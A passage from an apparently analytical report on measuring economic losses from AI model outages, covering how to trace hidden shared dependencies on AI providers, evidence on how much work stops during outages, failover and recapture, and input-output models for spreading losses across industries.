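Joint downtime ≈ βU + ((1 − β)U)²

| Share of downtime from the common provider (β) | Both suppliers down | Hours or minutes a year |
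|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0025% | 13 minutes |
| 1% | 0.0074% | 39 minutes |
| 10% | 0.052% | 4.6 hours |
| 50% | 0.25% | 22 hours |

Joint downtime doubles once β, the share of each supplier's downtime that comes from a shared cause, is about as large as U, the fraction of time each supplier is down. Here, that happens when a shared cause accounts for only 0.5% of each supplier's downtime.

A firm would notice 22 hours of joint failure in a year, but it could not learn from its records about a shared cause that produces a three-day outage once in ten years. Regulators care most about that second case. Some nuclear-safety methods instead estimate beta, the fraction of failures that have a shared cause, from a system's design, by scoring features known to prevent shared failures. For AI suppliers, the equivalent features would be separate providers, separate data centres and updates on different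 days.

In the loss formula, the mistake affects s, the impairment share after failover. Suppose a firm would lose 50% of its output with no alternative and 10% with a working backup. If the analyst records 10% but the backup uses the same provider, the estimated loss is a fifth of the true one.

### Published lists of subprocessors

A subprocessor is a company that handles personal data on behalf of a firm's supplier. Privacy contracts commonly require suppliers to name their subprocessors, so many software companies publish lists of them. These lists are the easiest source to start with. Microsoft also lets customers subscribe to notices of changes to its list, which give an analyst a dated record of new subprocessors.

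Software suppliers' legal documents are a badly incomplete record of the outside AI companies they use. DataGrail, which sells privacy software, compared the data contracts of 2,400 popular business software suppliers with their product documents, public code, marketing and connections to other services. VentureBeat (2026) reported that 63.6% of the suppliers that prominently advertised AI named no outside AI company in their legal documents.

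DataGrail treats this figure as the share of suppliers that fail to disclose an AI subprocessor, which is a stronger claim than the comparison described to VentureBeat supports. A supplier that names none might run its own model, or might buy one through a cloud company already on its list. Nightfall AI left Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM out of its own count because an entry for a cloud company doesn't show whether the supplier uses that company's AI services. DataGrail's chief executive, Daniel Barber, said he was very confident that the gaps were real, though his company sells the assessments that such gaps make necessary.

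The figure could also understate how many links are missing. Barber described a recruiting tool whose contract names Claude but which also uses OpenAI's and Google's models. A supplier like that would count as having disclosed because it named one provider, even though it left out the other two.

Even a complete list of a software company's subprocessors would leave out AI models that never handle personal data, such as one that checks engineering drawings. It also wouldn't show whether a model runs the core of the product or only a minor feature, such as a button that summarizes text. A provider's name on the list is good evidence that the company uses that provider, but the company could still depend on a provider that isn't listed.

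### Bills of materials and public code

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. An AI bill of materials adds models and the data used to train them. CycloneDX, one of the main formats, has fields for both models and outside services, so in principle a supplier could state in one file that its help desk uses Claude through a particular cloud provider.

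A software bill of materials generated automatically from code will often miss the model provider. It will list the library that the program uses to call a model, but many routers and hosts accept calls from the same library. The service's address usually sits in a settings file that the supplier can change in a minute. A bill of materials also describes one release of a program, while a customer of an online service never installs a release and may never receive a bill of materials.

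Someone therefore has to declare the provider by hand, and people often leave voluntary fields blank. In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that 35% of nearly 17,000 public programs, models and datasets had no declared licence. Provider declarations would probably be less complete, because a licence is easier to declare than a supply chain and rarely changes.

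The same researchers tried to find dependencies in the code itself. In February 2025 they searched popular public programs for 363 code patterns that load models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, then analysed each program to find which model it loads. Of the 28,065 programs they found using the model-loading libraries, they matched 12,180 (43%) to a specific model. All 50 matches they checked by hand were correct, so the true error rate is probably below 6%. The links this kind of scan finds are reliable, but it misses many, such as when a program reads the model's name from its settings at startup.

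The study covers the wrong dependencies for an outage estimate, because a downloaded model keeps running on its user's machines when OpenAI or Anthropic is down. A scan could look for calls to those companies' models instead, but most business software is private, so the method works best for public tools that other developers build on. A regulator with legal powers could ask suppliers to run a similar scan on their own code and report only the results.

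### Scans of traffic and domain records

Researchers have measured hidden dependence most thoroughly among websites, where much of the chain is visible from outside. In *Analyzing Third Party Service Dependencies in Modern Web Services* (2020), Kashaf, Sekar and Agarwal studied the 100,000 most popular sites and three services that they need:

- the domain name system (DNS), which turns a site's name into a network address;
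- content delivery networks;
- certificate authorities, which vouch for a site's identity.

The researchers used each site's records to determine whether an outside company ran each of three services, then checked those companies in the same way. They counted a site as critically dependent if it had no second supplier for a service, and found that 89% of sites were critically dependent on an outside company for at least one of the three.

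The second step of the search found much more dependence. DNSMadeEasy, a DNS company, was critical to about 1% of the sites directly. But DigiCert, the largest certificate authority, relied on it, which raised DNSMadeEasy's reach to 25% of the sites. When Kashaf and colleagues added all such links between certificate authorities and DNS companies, the share of sites that critically depended on just three DNS companies rose from 40% to 72%.

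Those figures are a better measure of how many sites have indirect links to a provider than of how much would be lost if it failed. A browser may check with a certificate authority that a site's certificate is still valid, but most browsers load the page anyway if they get no answer, so probably far fewer than 25% of the sites would have become unreachable if DNSMadeEasy had failed. Other indirect links have stopped sites from working. In 2016, an attack on the DNS company Dyn made Pinterest unreachable because Pinterest used the content delivery network Fastly, which used Dyn.

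Later work has traced the same kind of chain to individual public bodies. *Analysis of DNS Dependencies and their Security Implications in Australia* (2024) shows that a failure at Akamai could affect the website of Glen Eira, a council in Melbourne. The website doesn't use Akamai directly, but it uses the telecommunications company Optus, which does.

The method works poorly for AI models. A visitor's browser has to contact a website's DNS and content delivery companies, so a researcher who visits the site can see them. A call to a model normally goes from the software supplier's servers to the model provider's, so the visitor sees only the supplier. Kashaf and colleagues named dependencies invisible to the user's machine as a limit of their own study, and most dependencies on AI models are of this kind. A firm can use its own network logs to find staff who open ChatGPT in a browser, but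 this captures only direct use.

Another approach is to send questions to a product and infer the model from its answers. Auditors have developed such tests because some resellers charge for one model and supply another. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found substitution widespread among the resellers it audited and warned that a single check is not enough, because resellers switch models without disclosing it. Partial substitution is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests for it by measuring how surprising each answer would be if the named model had written it. The test was evaluated on almost 144,000 responses, from 26 honest services running two downloadable models and seven services running substitutes. A regulator could not easily use this test on a closed model, because it requires the model's own probabilities. These methods also work poorly without a starting guess about which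 model is in use, since most return only a yes or no on whether a substitution has occurred, as *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) notes.

An easier test is to record which products report trouble while a provider is down, then repeat the exercise at the next outage. Suppose that 10,000 products each have unrelated trouble 1% of the time. About 100 would match one outage by chance, about one would match two, and almost none would match three. The test will miss some dependent products, because many companies don't report small problems and a product with good failover will show no trouble at all. Missing the products with good failover does little harm to a loss estimate as long as the failover keeps working.

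### Public documents and supplier questionnaires

Cen and colleagues assembled the widest public map so far. Starting from 36 model companies, they searched the web month by month from November 2022 to October 2026 and used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents. After filtering, the map has 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. When they checked 50 relationships by hand, 45 were correct in every detail, four had sources that could no longer be checked and one had the wrong status.

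On the map, 80.1% of links appear in only one document and 11.6% in exactly two. Ecologists use counts like these to estimate how many species a survey has missed. A common formula squares the number of species seen once and divides the result by double the number seen twice. For every 100 links on the map, that gives 80.1² ÷ (2 × 11.6), or about 277 missing links, so the map may hold little more than a quarter of the links that documents of this kind could reveal. The estimate is very rough because the map counts a relationship again in each month it appears, which makes links look rarer than they are, while reporters who copy each other's stories make links look more common. Neither the map nor the estimate includes deals that nobody publicises.

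The map also makes it easy to overstate a provider's reach. It shows 236 links for Anthropic in the supply of goods and services, including both suppliers and customers, and 924 organisations within two steps downstream. Many of those two-step paths will run through companies the size of Google or Microsoft, which sell thousands of things that contain no Anthropic model. A two-step path is a reason to ask the organisation about its dependence, but an analyst needs evidence about the product before counting one.

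Annual reports provide a little more evidence of this dependence. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to classify 9,821 reports from UK listed companies. About two-thirds of the 2025 reports mentioned AI. Companies that name an AI supplier mostly name one of a few large ones, most often Microsoft, but the supplier's name doesn't show whose model the product uses. In a test against human labels, the language model was wrong about a third of the passages it tagged as naming a supplier, so counts based on its tags are probably too high.

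The remaining method is to send companies a questionnaire. This can uncover dependence in private contracts, and it is the only method here that can also show how much of a product would stop working in an outage. But the answers become less accurate with each level of suppliers the question has to pass through. If 80% of companies at each level answer correctly, a question that passes through three levels gets a correct answer about 51% of the time.

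A regulator could gather this information with far fewer questionnaires than firms acting separately. If 1,000 firms each question their 20 software suppliers, the suppliers receive 20,000 questionnaires. If there are only 500 different suppliers among them, a regulator could learn the same thing by sending 500. Each firm would then need to report only the names of its suppliers, which it already knows.

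### What the EU register records about subcontractors

The register of technology contracts that EU financial firms keep under DORA already has a place for chains. Copla, which sells software for keeping the register, explains how it works. Each company in a chain receives a rank. The firm's direct supplier has rank 1, its subcontractor rank 2, and so on without limit. Each row also identifies the company that receives the service. A bank whose help desk uses a resold model might file three rows:

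| Rank | Company | Who receives its service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | help-desk software company | the bank |
| 2 | cloud platform that resells the model | help-desk software company |
| 3 | AI provider | cloud platform |

All three rows carry the reference number of the bank's only contract, which is with the help-desk company. If another bank reaches the same AI provider through a different supplier, a supervisor can search for the provider's legal identifier to find the common link, which an analyst needs to detect false redundancy.

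The firm has to report subcontractors only when the service supports a critical or important function and they "effectively underpin" that service, meaning that their failure would impair its security or continuity. However, when a company in the firm's own group supplies the service, the firm must report at least the first subcontractor outside the group, even for less important functions.

The first limit leaves out many links, but they may account for little of the loss. If only five of a bank's 20 suppliers support critical functions, a perfectly completed register would show a hidden link to provider A at 23% of such banks, although 64% have one. The missing links are in functions that the bank considers less important. But hundreds of firms may each have classed the same kind of work as unimportant because losing it for an hour would do little harm to one firm, and their combined loss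 could be large.

The second limit is more troubling because it relies on a judgement that can be wrong when backup providers share a point of failure. A help-desk company with two AI providers could reasonably argue that neither one's failure would interrupt its service, and the bank could then leave both out of the register. If the two share a data centre, the register would omit the link that makes them fail together. A bank also has to get subcontractors' identifiers through its direct supplier, so an error or refusal by that supplier, at rank 1, hides everything beyond it.

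### Whether disclosure duties could fill the gaps

A regulator could require every software company above a certain size to report which AI providers its products use. The usual objection is trade secrecy, since a supplier's choice of model reveals something about its costs and its product. This objection has some force for prices and volumes but is weaker for providers' names, which Microsoft and many others already publish. A full public map would show attackers which company to hit, so there is a good case for keeping the filings confidential. A firm checking its backup only needs to know whether two suppliers share a provider or a data centre, and the regulator could tell it that without naming anyone.

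The cost of disclosure depends mainly on how the rule is designed. Placing the duty on software companies avoids thousands of duplicate questionnaires, and a threshold can exempt small companies. But a small supplier may be critical to one industry, such as the only maker of booking software for dental clinics. A threshold based on the customers' combined output would cover that supplier, whereas one based on the supplier's own revenue might not.

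The hardest problem for a filing requirement is how quickly the models change. In September 2025, GitHub's *Auto model selection for Copilot in VS Code in public preview* (2025) named five models that the router could choose. On 10 December, GitHub (2025) again named five, but three were different. A yearly filing of model names would have been out of date within three months. But all ten entries came from OpenAI or Anthropic, so a filing that named only the providers would still have been right. A regulator interested in whole-company outages can therefore ask for provider names, and would need model names only to estimate the loss from the withdrawal of a single model.

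A supplier's providers can also change, as Microsoft's addition of Anthropic shows. Suppose each supplier changes its provider once every two years on average, at random times. About 21% of entries would then be wrong on a typical day with yearly filings, compared with 2% with monthly filings. Requiring suppliers to report each change within a month would be about as accurate as monthly filings, and suppliers would not have to file when nothing had changed.

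When a product routes requests among several AI providers, a list of the providers it may use doesn't show how much it depends on each one. A product that sends 1% of its requests to a provider would look the same as one that sends 99%. Some routers already have the data to calculate these shares. OpenRouter logs the model and host for every request, according to *State of AI* (2026), which drew on billions of these records. Routers could report monthly totals for each provider without revealing any customer's data. They could also report how many requests reached another model during the last outage and how many failed.

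## How much work stops when the model is unavailable

A regulator that knows which firms depend on a provider still needs s, the impairment share. Firms can estimate their own, but people are poor judges of how much a tool speeds them up. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea to work without AI models for four days. The participants often underestimated how long their tasks would take. Better evidence comes from real outages and from Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023.

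### Outages as natural experiments

The ideal test would cut off randomly chosen workers from the model and compare them with the rest. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried something similar in 2026 to measure how much AI speeds up software developers. Bowley (2026) reports in *METR's developer productivity research* that METR could not complete the experiment, partly because developers refused to work without AI. METR (2026) has suggested shorter, more intense experiments and possibly higher pay.

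An outage is a natural experiment because users don't choose whether to lose access. The simplest method compares output during the outage with output at the same time on earlier days. A ban in one country allows a stronger comparison, called difference-in-differences. If output in the banned country falls from 100 to 97 while output in a neighbouring country rises from 100 to 102, the estimated effect of the ban is a loss of 5. This estimate is correct only if output in the two countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount, no other event affected only one of them, and the ban did not affect the neighbour.

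Users can rarely predict outages, but the timing isn't fully random. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) compiles a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI and infrastructure providers. Among failures that affected developers and had a stated cause, 19% came from overloaded capacity and 27% from a cloud company the provider relied on. These shares cover only a small minority of incidents, because 95% of the providers' status reports give no cause. *Ookla*, IEEE ComSoc's summary of user outage reports, also links many of ChatGPT's worst days to surges in demand or model updates.

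When overload causes an outage, comparing that day with ordinary days makes the loss look too small. If a busy day would have brought 110 units of work instead of the usual 100, and the outage cuts that by 10%, the result is 99, which looks like a loss of only 1%. When a cloud failure causes the outage, the loss looks too large, because the failure also stops work that never used AI. Researchers can exclude outages that coincide with known cloud failures, but they can't identify the ones nobody disclosed.

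### Stock trading without ChatGPT

Economists studied the effect of outages on stock trading early because exchanges record every trade to the millisecond. In *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found that US trading volume fell significantly while ChatGPT was down, and fell more for companies with fresh corporate news. The study covers eight outages between February and August 2023, lasting from 18 minutes to four hours, according to Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market*, an article from Singapore Management University, where the three economists worked.

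The size of the fall is less clear, since Chong gives it as roughly 10% of average volume and another SMU article about the same study gives roughly 6%. Chong also reports that the marked decline began only about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to digest information rather than to place orders. For this kind of work, the impairment share starts near zero and rises as people use up material they have already prepared.

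*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) studied trading by small private investors during 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024. For each of 2,340 stocks, it compared five-minute intervals during an outage with the same clock times on the five previous trading days. Retail trading volume fell by 5.6% and the number of trades by 6.3%. The published figures imply a 95% range of about 1% to 10% for the fall in volume.

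The 5.6% drop is an average over all retail trading, including trades by people who never use AI. He cites surveys in which more than 40% of retail investors use AI tools for investment decisions. If 40% of investors use them and normally do 40% of the trading, their volume fell by about 14%. ChatGPT had about 77% of the traffic to the leading AI tools, and if only that share of users lost access, their trading fell by about 18%.

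However, fewer trades don't necessarily mean less value. He found that share prices were less volatile during outages and that trading costs fell slightly, because ChatGPT seemed to lead investors to make the same trades at the same time. Cheng and colleagues found that AI-assisted trading makes prices more informative in the long run. Trading volume is good evidence that people change what they do within an hour of losing a model, but it doesn't measure value added.

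### Why the studies of Italy's ban disagree

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The ban ended in late April. Two teams measured the effect using public records from GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and their results appear to conflict.

In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) compared more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before Italy's ChatGPT ban and the four after. Experienced Italian programmers produced about as much as before, apart from a small fall in routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced Italian programmers were about 10% more likely to produce any output on the first two business days of the ban, but this effect then shrank.

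*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) tracked 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before Italy's ban on ChatGPT, the four weeks of the ban and four weeks after it. Losing access reduced productivity by 6.4%, and novices had gained the most from having ChatGPT.

The length of the studies probably explains much of the difference. A programmer who loses a tool on Monday can still finish and upload work that was nearly done, so the first days may look normal or even busy. The four days Kreitmeir and Raschky studied were also the Monday to Thursday before Easter. A small rise that week is compatible with a fall over the whole month.

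The two teams also measured different things. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a person did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues combined new projects, code changes and requests to merge code into one measure. If someone makes two code changes on each of two days instead of ten on one day, their number of active days doubles but their number of changes falls by 60%.

Kreitmeir and Raschky also suggest that the novices gained because ChatGPT was often wrong. They cite a test in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were incorrect and readers overlooked the errors 39% of the time. Readers therefore missed an error in about one answer in five, and a beginner might well have worked faster without ChatGPT.

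Neither result is a good guide to an outage in late 2026. The ban covered only ChatGPT, so GitHub Copilot and rival chatbots stayed available, and programmers could get round the block with a virtual private network. Most of them had used ChatGPT for a few months at most. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports one estimate, based on data up to 2024, that generative AI is associated with only 2.4% more code changes. Recent estimates for programmers who use coding agents are many times higher.

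### When the stopped worker is an agent

When Claude failed on 24 February 2026, the startup founder Yuchen Jin joked in a post that productivity across Silicon Valley had dropped 90%. NDTV's *Brief Claude AI Outage Led To "90% Productivity Drop In Silicon Valley"* reported the post, and its figure is the best-known one for a coding outage. But Jin also said he had not written a line of code himself in two months, and an outage can stop nearly all work for someone who works that way.

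Wu's study measured the effect of outages on one unusual group, the operators of automated trading programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain. The blockchain records each new program's release and every trade by existing programs, so Wu could separate writing software from using it. The table shows how many operators released a new program after an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, compared with an ordinary day.

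| Day | Operators releasing a program | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the outage | 67% of usual | 49% to 92% |
| One day later | 82% | 57% to 117% |
| Two days later | 66% | 51% to 86% |
| Three days later | 123% | 90% to 169% |

Over the four days, releases of trading programs fell by about 15%, with a range from almost nothing to 31%. The same operators' releases unrelated to trading did not clearly fall. Programs already in operation kept trading at 99% of their usual rate during outages. Wu's explanation is that operators use AI to write and test their programs, but the finished programs run without it.

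The daily figures look too large to come from lost hours alone. Operators work around the clock, so a complete stop for eight hours should cut a day's releases by only about a third. Wu's hourly data show a fall of about 32% during OpenAI's outages, which over eight hours would reduce the day's total by about 11%. Wu suggests that interrupted tests could delay releases for longer than the outage itself. Chance may also play a part, because operators released fewer than four such programs a day on average. On Base, a cheaper network linked to Ethereum, the fall two days after an outage was only 12%, and hourly releases did not change when Wu pooled the outages of all providers.

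Wu can't see which operators use AI, so Wu's figures, like He's, average over users and non-users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) gives some idea of how much work agents do alone. It combines public GitHub data with Microsoft's usage records for more than 100,000 developers. Tools that work alongside a programmer raised the number of code changes to about 2.4 times the earlier level. Adding autonomous agents, which finish tasks without supervision, raised it to 2.8 times. About a seventh of the changes (0.4 out of 2.8) came from adding these agents, and during an outage those changes stop completely unless somebody takes over the tasks.

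Taking over a model's work may get harder the longer people have relied on it. *Agents That Teach* (2026) describes a controlled study in which developers who used AI scored 17% lower on a later comprehension test than those who did the same tasks without it. One participant in Oh and colleagues' trial had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT and would not have joined if one had been due that week. But Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down. They seem to have learned the assistant's better answers, which is easier when a person reads every answer than when an AI agent does the whole job.

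### From code to released software

When the model is unavailable, coding activity falls by more than the output of finished software. Demirer and colleagues measured the effect of AI tools at each stage of production and found smaller effects at stages closer to the customer. The last column of the table shows how far output would fall if it returned to its level before AI. A gain of g becomes a loss of g ÷ (1 + g), so a gain of 180% becomes a loss of 64%.

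| Stage | Output with AI, compared with before | Fall if the gain disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | 94% |
| Code changes | 2.8 times | 64% |
| Requests to merge changes | 2.5 times | 60% |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times | 33% |
| Releases | 1.3 times | 23% |

Estimating the loss from lines of code would give a figure four times as large as estimating it from releases. Even the figure based on releases may overstate the value at stake, because total use of new apps had not risen in any of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined.

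The gain shrinks because people still have to review, test and approve what the tools write. A team's agents might write 28 changes a day where people used to write 10, while its reviewers can approve only 13. If the agents stop and people go back to writing 10, releases fall from 13 a day to 10, a drop of 23%. But if 30 finished changes are already waiting for review, the reviewers can continue at full speed for ten days, and customers won't notice an outage of a few hours.

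The same bottleneck can also increase the loss. If the team is out of practice and can make only five changes a day by hand, releases fall by 62% once the queue is empty. The 23% figure therefore holds only if people can still code by hand as fast as they used to, which becomes less safe to assume each year.

Office work shows a similar gap between time saved on tasks and changes in output. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) asked workers how much time AI saved them on particular tasks and how much their output had changed. The two were almost uncorrelated (0.008). If workers use the saved time as slack or to take extra care, they can give up some of that slack or care during an outage without producing less. These are workers' own estimates, though, and 36% of users reported that their output had fallen.

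### What failover can save

A firm with a second provider can lose much less if it has prepared to switch. The backup account needs a usage limit high enough for a full day's work, the firm's software has to send requests in the format the other model accepts, and staff must have permission to give that model the same data. The second provider may also be overloaded if many firms switch at once.

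Models also differ in what they do well. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, written at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, warns that a model that leads in coding may handle long customer conversations poorly. A bank can't test the alternatives on its own work until each model has passed supplier, security and data-handling checks, a process Hudson calls hard to sustain as the number of models grows. A firm that hasn't finished these checks when an outage begins won't finish them before service returns.

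The saving from failover depends on three fractions:

s = s₀ × (1 − m × q × w)

Here s₀ is the impairment share with no backup, m the share of the affected work that can move, q the fraction of normal output that the backup achieves on that work, and w the fraction of the outage during which the firm is using a working backup. On 3 September 2026, an office that took half an hour to switch from Claude to ChatGPT would have had a working alternative for 109 of the outage's 173 minutes by OpenAI's account of its own failure, and for only 50 minutes by the longer account. If the office loses 60% of its output without a backup and can move half of the affected work at 90% of normal output, its impairment share is 43% in the first case and 52% in the second. The backup would save no output in an outage shorter than the half hour it takes to switch.

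Adding a third provider might not have helped much that morning either. Tauschek reports in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* that outside monitoring showed a shorter period of failures in Google's Gemini API, although Google posted no incident. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so there are few independent backups to choose from in any case.

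There seems to be no reliable count of how many developers keep a working backup, and the indirect evidence conflicts. One participant in Oh and colleagues' trial was used to switching from ChatGPT to Grok for a second opinion, which suggests that switching is easy for someone using a chat window. Bonabi and colleagues tested whether Italian programmers had switched to other models and concluded that any switching had little effect on the study's results. The operators in Wu's study released fewer programs during OpenAI's outages even though rival models were usually available, so many of them had no backup or did not use it in time.

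Surveys could add to the confusion, because "having a backup" can mean several things. Of 100 developers, 60 might have an account with a second provider, 25 might have tested their software on it, and 10 might have run a full day's work through it. Any of these numbers could appear in a headline as the share with a backup, although only the 10 have shown that their backup can handle a full day's work.

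### Which work people make up later

Recapture can cancel much of the loss from a short outage. Participants in Oh and colleagues' trial responded to the missing models in four ways, each with a different effect on the loss:

- One put tasks off until the study was over. This work counts as recaptured if it still has its full value when done.
- Another worked overtime. The output survives, but the extra hours have a cost.
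- Some accepted a lower standard, such as sending emails in imperfect English. Output figures miss this loss.
- Some gave tasks up entirely, and that output is gone.

Wu's figures suggest that r, the recaptured fraction, was roughly 27% for new trading programs. Over the first three days, releases fell short of a normal day's total by 33%, 18% and 34%, which adds up to 85% of a normal day's releases. On the fourth day, they exceeded the normal total by 23%, recovering about 27% of the shortfall (23 ÷ 85). The rebound could be chance, however, and some programs may have come out after the four days that Wu examined.

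Recapture fails when the work loses its value quickly. A customer who buys a bicycle part from another shop will not come back for the same part, and an analysis of company news is worth little once prices have moved. Recapture also fails when firms have no spare capacity. A team that normally works at 90% of capacity and loses 30% of its output for three hours can catch up in about eight hours at full capacity. After a five-day outage, the same team would need 108 working hours, or almost three weeks. If its customers will wait only one week, it recaptures 37% of the loss.

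Automated work may catch up faster because agents can run overnight once the model returns. But other customers' agents will be clearing their queues at the same time, and someone still has to review the results in the morning.

### Adjusting for the same thing twice

An observed fall in output already reflects any switching to other models. If a group of users would have lost 20% of their output with no alternative, but half of the affected work moved to another model, observed output falls by 10%. An analyst who then halves that figure to account for switching gets 5%, half of the true loss. Similarly, if some investors switched to alternatives, the trading results understate the full effect of AI.

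An analyst can also adjust twice for adoption and recapture. The 5.6% figure from He covers all retail trading, so an analyst should not multiply it by the share of investors who use AI. Multiplying it by 40% for adoption and 50% for failover would wrongly reduce it to 1.1%. Wu's 15% fall over four days already includes the rebound on the last day, but the 33% fall on the day of the outage does not.

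A firm that reports in a questionnaire what it would lose without any model has given s₀, so the analyst does need to subtract failover. A figure from a past outage can also be too low for a future one if the models people switched to last time fail as well.

### A range for each type of use

The ranges below are judgements based on this evidence, for an outage of a few hours during working time. Each is the share of output lost in the activity that uses the model, after users switch to alternatives where they can and before any lost work is recaptured later.

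| Type of use | Impairment share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Running software that AI helped to write but that calls no model | 0–5% | Wu's live trading programs kept 99% of their usual activity |
| Help with drafting, searching and routine questions | 0–10% | support staff kept their pace; Italian programmers lost 6.4% |
| Research and analysis that people can do more slowly by hand | 5–20% | He's results imply 14–18% among likely users |
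| Writing new software with coding agents | 15–50% | a 23% fall in releases if the gain disappears; a third fewer new trading programs |
| A product that calls the model but leaves customers a simpler route | 10–70% | no outage study; depends on how many customers take the other route |
| Autonomous agents doing work that nobody does by hand | 40–100% | everything stops without a backup |

The low end of the range for autonomous agents assumes a good backup, where 80% of the work can move to a second model, that model produces 90% of normal output on it, and the switch takes half an hour of a three-hour outage. The ranges for office work and coding could be too low for an outage of several days, because workers would run out of prepared material and work to review, although firms would also have more time to switch.

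To get the impairment share s for a whole firm, the analyst weights each activity by its share of the firm's value added. If a software company earns 30% of its value added from writing new software and 70% from running an existing product that does not call a model, s is between 4.5% and 18.5%. If the existing product calls the failed model but customers can still use a simpler route, the range becomes 11.5% to 64%.

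## Spreading the loss across industries with input-output models

The direct loss formula leaves out losses to the suppliers and customers of the firms that stop. Economists often estimate this indirect loss from an input-output table, which records how much each industry sells to the others and to final buyers. Statistics offices already publish these tables, so the method is inexpensive, and one calculation covers the whole economy. But the result depends heavily on the direction in which the analyst passes the loss along. A version popular in disaster research passes it from customers to suppliers, but in an AI outage most of it passes from suppliers to customers.

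### A three-industry table

The hypothetical economy below has three industries. Each row shows where an industry's sales go, in millions of dollars a day, and each column shows what an industry buys.

| Seller | Digital services | Business services | Goods and retail | Final buyers | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital services | 10 | 30 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Business services | 10 | 20 | 60 | 110 | 200 |
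| Goods and retail | 5 | 10 | 100 | 285 | 400 |
| Value added | 75 | 140 | 220 | | |

Final buyers are households, governments, investors and foreign customers. The digital services industry buys 25 of inputs to produce 100 of output, so its value added is 75. Total sales are 700, but total value added, which equals gross domestic product (GDP), is 435. Final buyers spend the same amount. The other 265 is sales between businesses.

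### Passing lost demand to suppliers

Wassily Leontief, who developed input-output analysis in the 1930s, assumed that each industry needs its inputs in fixed proportions. Dividing each column of the input-output table by the buying industry's total output gives those proportions.

| Input from | Per dollar of digital services | Per dollar of business services | Per dollar of goods and retail |
|---|---|---|---|
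| Digital services | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Business services | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Goods and retail | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

These nine numbers form a matrix, A. If x is the list of the industries' outputs and c the list of what final buyers take from each, then Ax is what each industry sells to other businesses. As *Propagation of Economic Shocks in Input-Output Networks* and every textbook on the subject start from, output is the sum of the two:

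x = Ax + c

Solving for x gives

x = (I − A)⁻¹c

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The matrix (I − A)⁻¹ is the Leontief inverse. It equals I + A + A² + A³ and so on, and each term adds one more round of purchases.

Suppose final buyers spend 10 less on digital services. Digital firms then need fewer inputs, so they buy 1 less from each other, 1 less from business services and 0.5 less from goods and retail. These lost sales, 2.5 in total, cause further cuts of 0.775, then about 0.25, and the rounds soon become negligible. The Leontief inverse adds up all the rounds. Its column for digital services is 1.139, 0.141 and 0.085, so digital services loses 11.4, business services 1.4, and goods and retail 0.9, for a total of 13.7.

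### The inoperability model

Haimes and Jiang adapted Leontief's equation to failing infrastructure in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures* (2001), and Santos and Haimes later extended it to economic losses from terrorism and other disruptions. The model measures inoperability, the fraction of an industry's normal output that it fails to produce. *Inoperability input‐output modeling of disruptions to interdependent economic systems* (Santos, 2006) reports inoperability as a percentage alongside the monetary loss.

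The derivation takes three steps. Let Δx be normal output minus actual output, and Δc the same difference for final demand. Leontief's equation holds both before and during the disruption, so subtracting one from the other gives Δx = AΔx + Δc. Dividing each industry's line by its normal output turns dollars into fractions:

q = A\*q + c\*

and solving for q gives

q = (I − A\*)⁻¹c\*

The symbols are:

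- q, the list of inoperabilities, one for each industry (not the backup quality that had the same letter in the failover formula);
- c\*, the final demand that each industry loses, divided by its normal output;
- A\*, the interdependence matrix, which shows what share of each industry's output every other industry normally buys;
- I, the identity matrix again.

In matrix notation, A\* = x̂⁻¹Ax̂, where x̂ has the outputs on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For the three industries, A\* is the original table with each row divided by the seller's output.

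| Seller | Share bought by digital services | Share bought by business services | Share bought by goods and retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital services | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Business services | 5% | 10% | 30% |
| Goods and retail | 1.25% | 2.5% | 25% |

A loss of 10 in final demand is a tenth of digital services' output, so c\* is 0.1 for that industry and zero for the others. The model gives inoperabilities of 11.4%, 0.70% and 0.21%. Multiplying these by outputs of 100, 200 and 400 gives the same losses as before, which again total 13.7.

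In the calculation, business services loses 0.7% of its output because digital services, which normally buys 5% of what business services sells, is now buying less. The term "inoperability" can be misread to mean that the loss occurs because business services staff cannot work without their software.

### Passing lost supply to customers

When Claude stops, a software company that builds on it can't deliver its product, though customers want it as much as before. An AI outage is therefore a failure of supply. This matters for the bicycle shop with the AI assistant, which belongs to the goods and retail industry. In the inoperability model, that industry loses only because digital firms buy fewer goods, such as office chairs, and the model leaves out the orders the shop itself loses.

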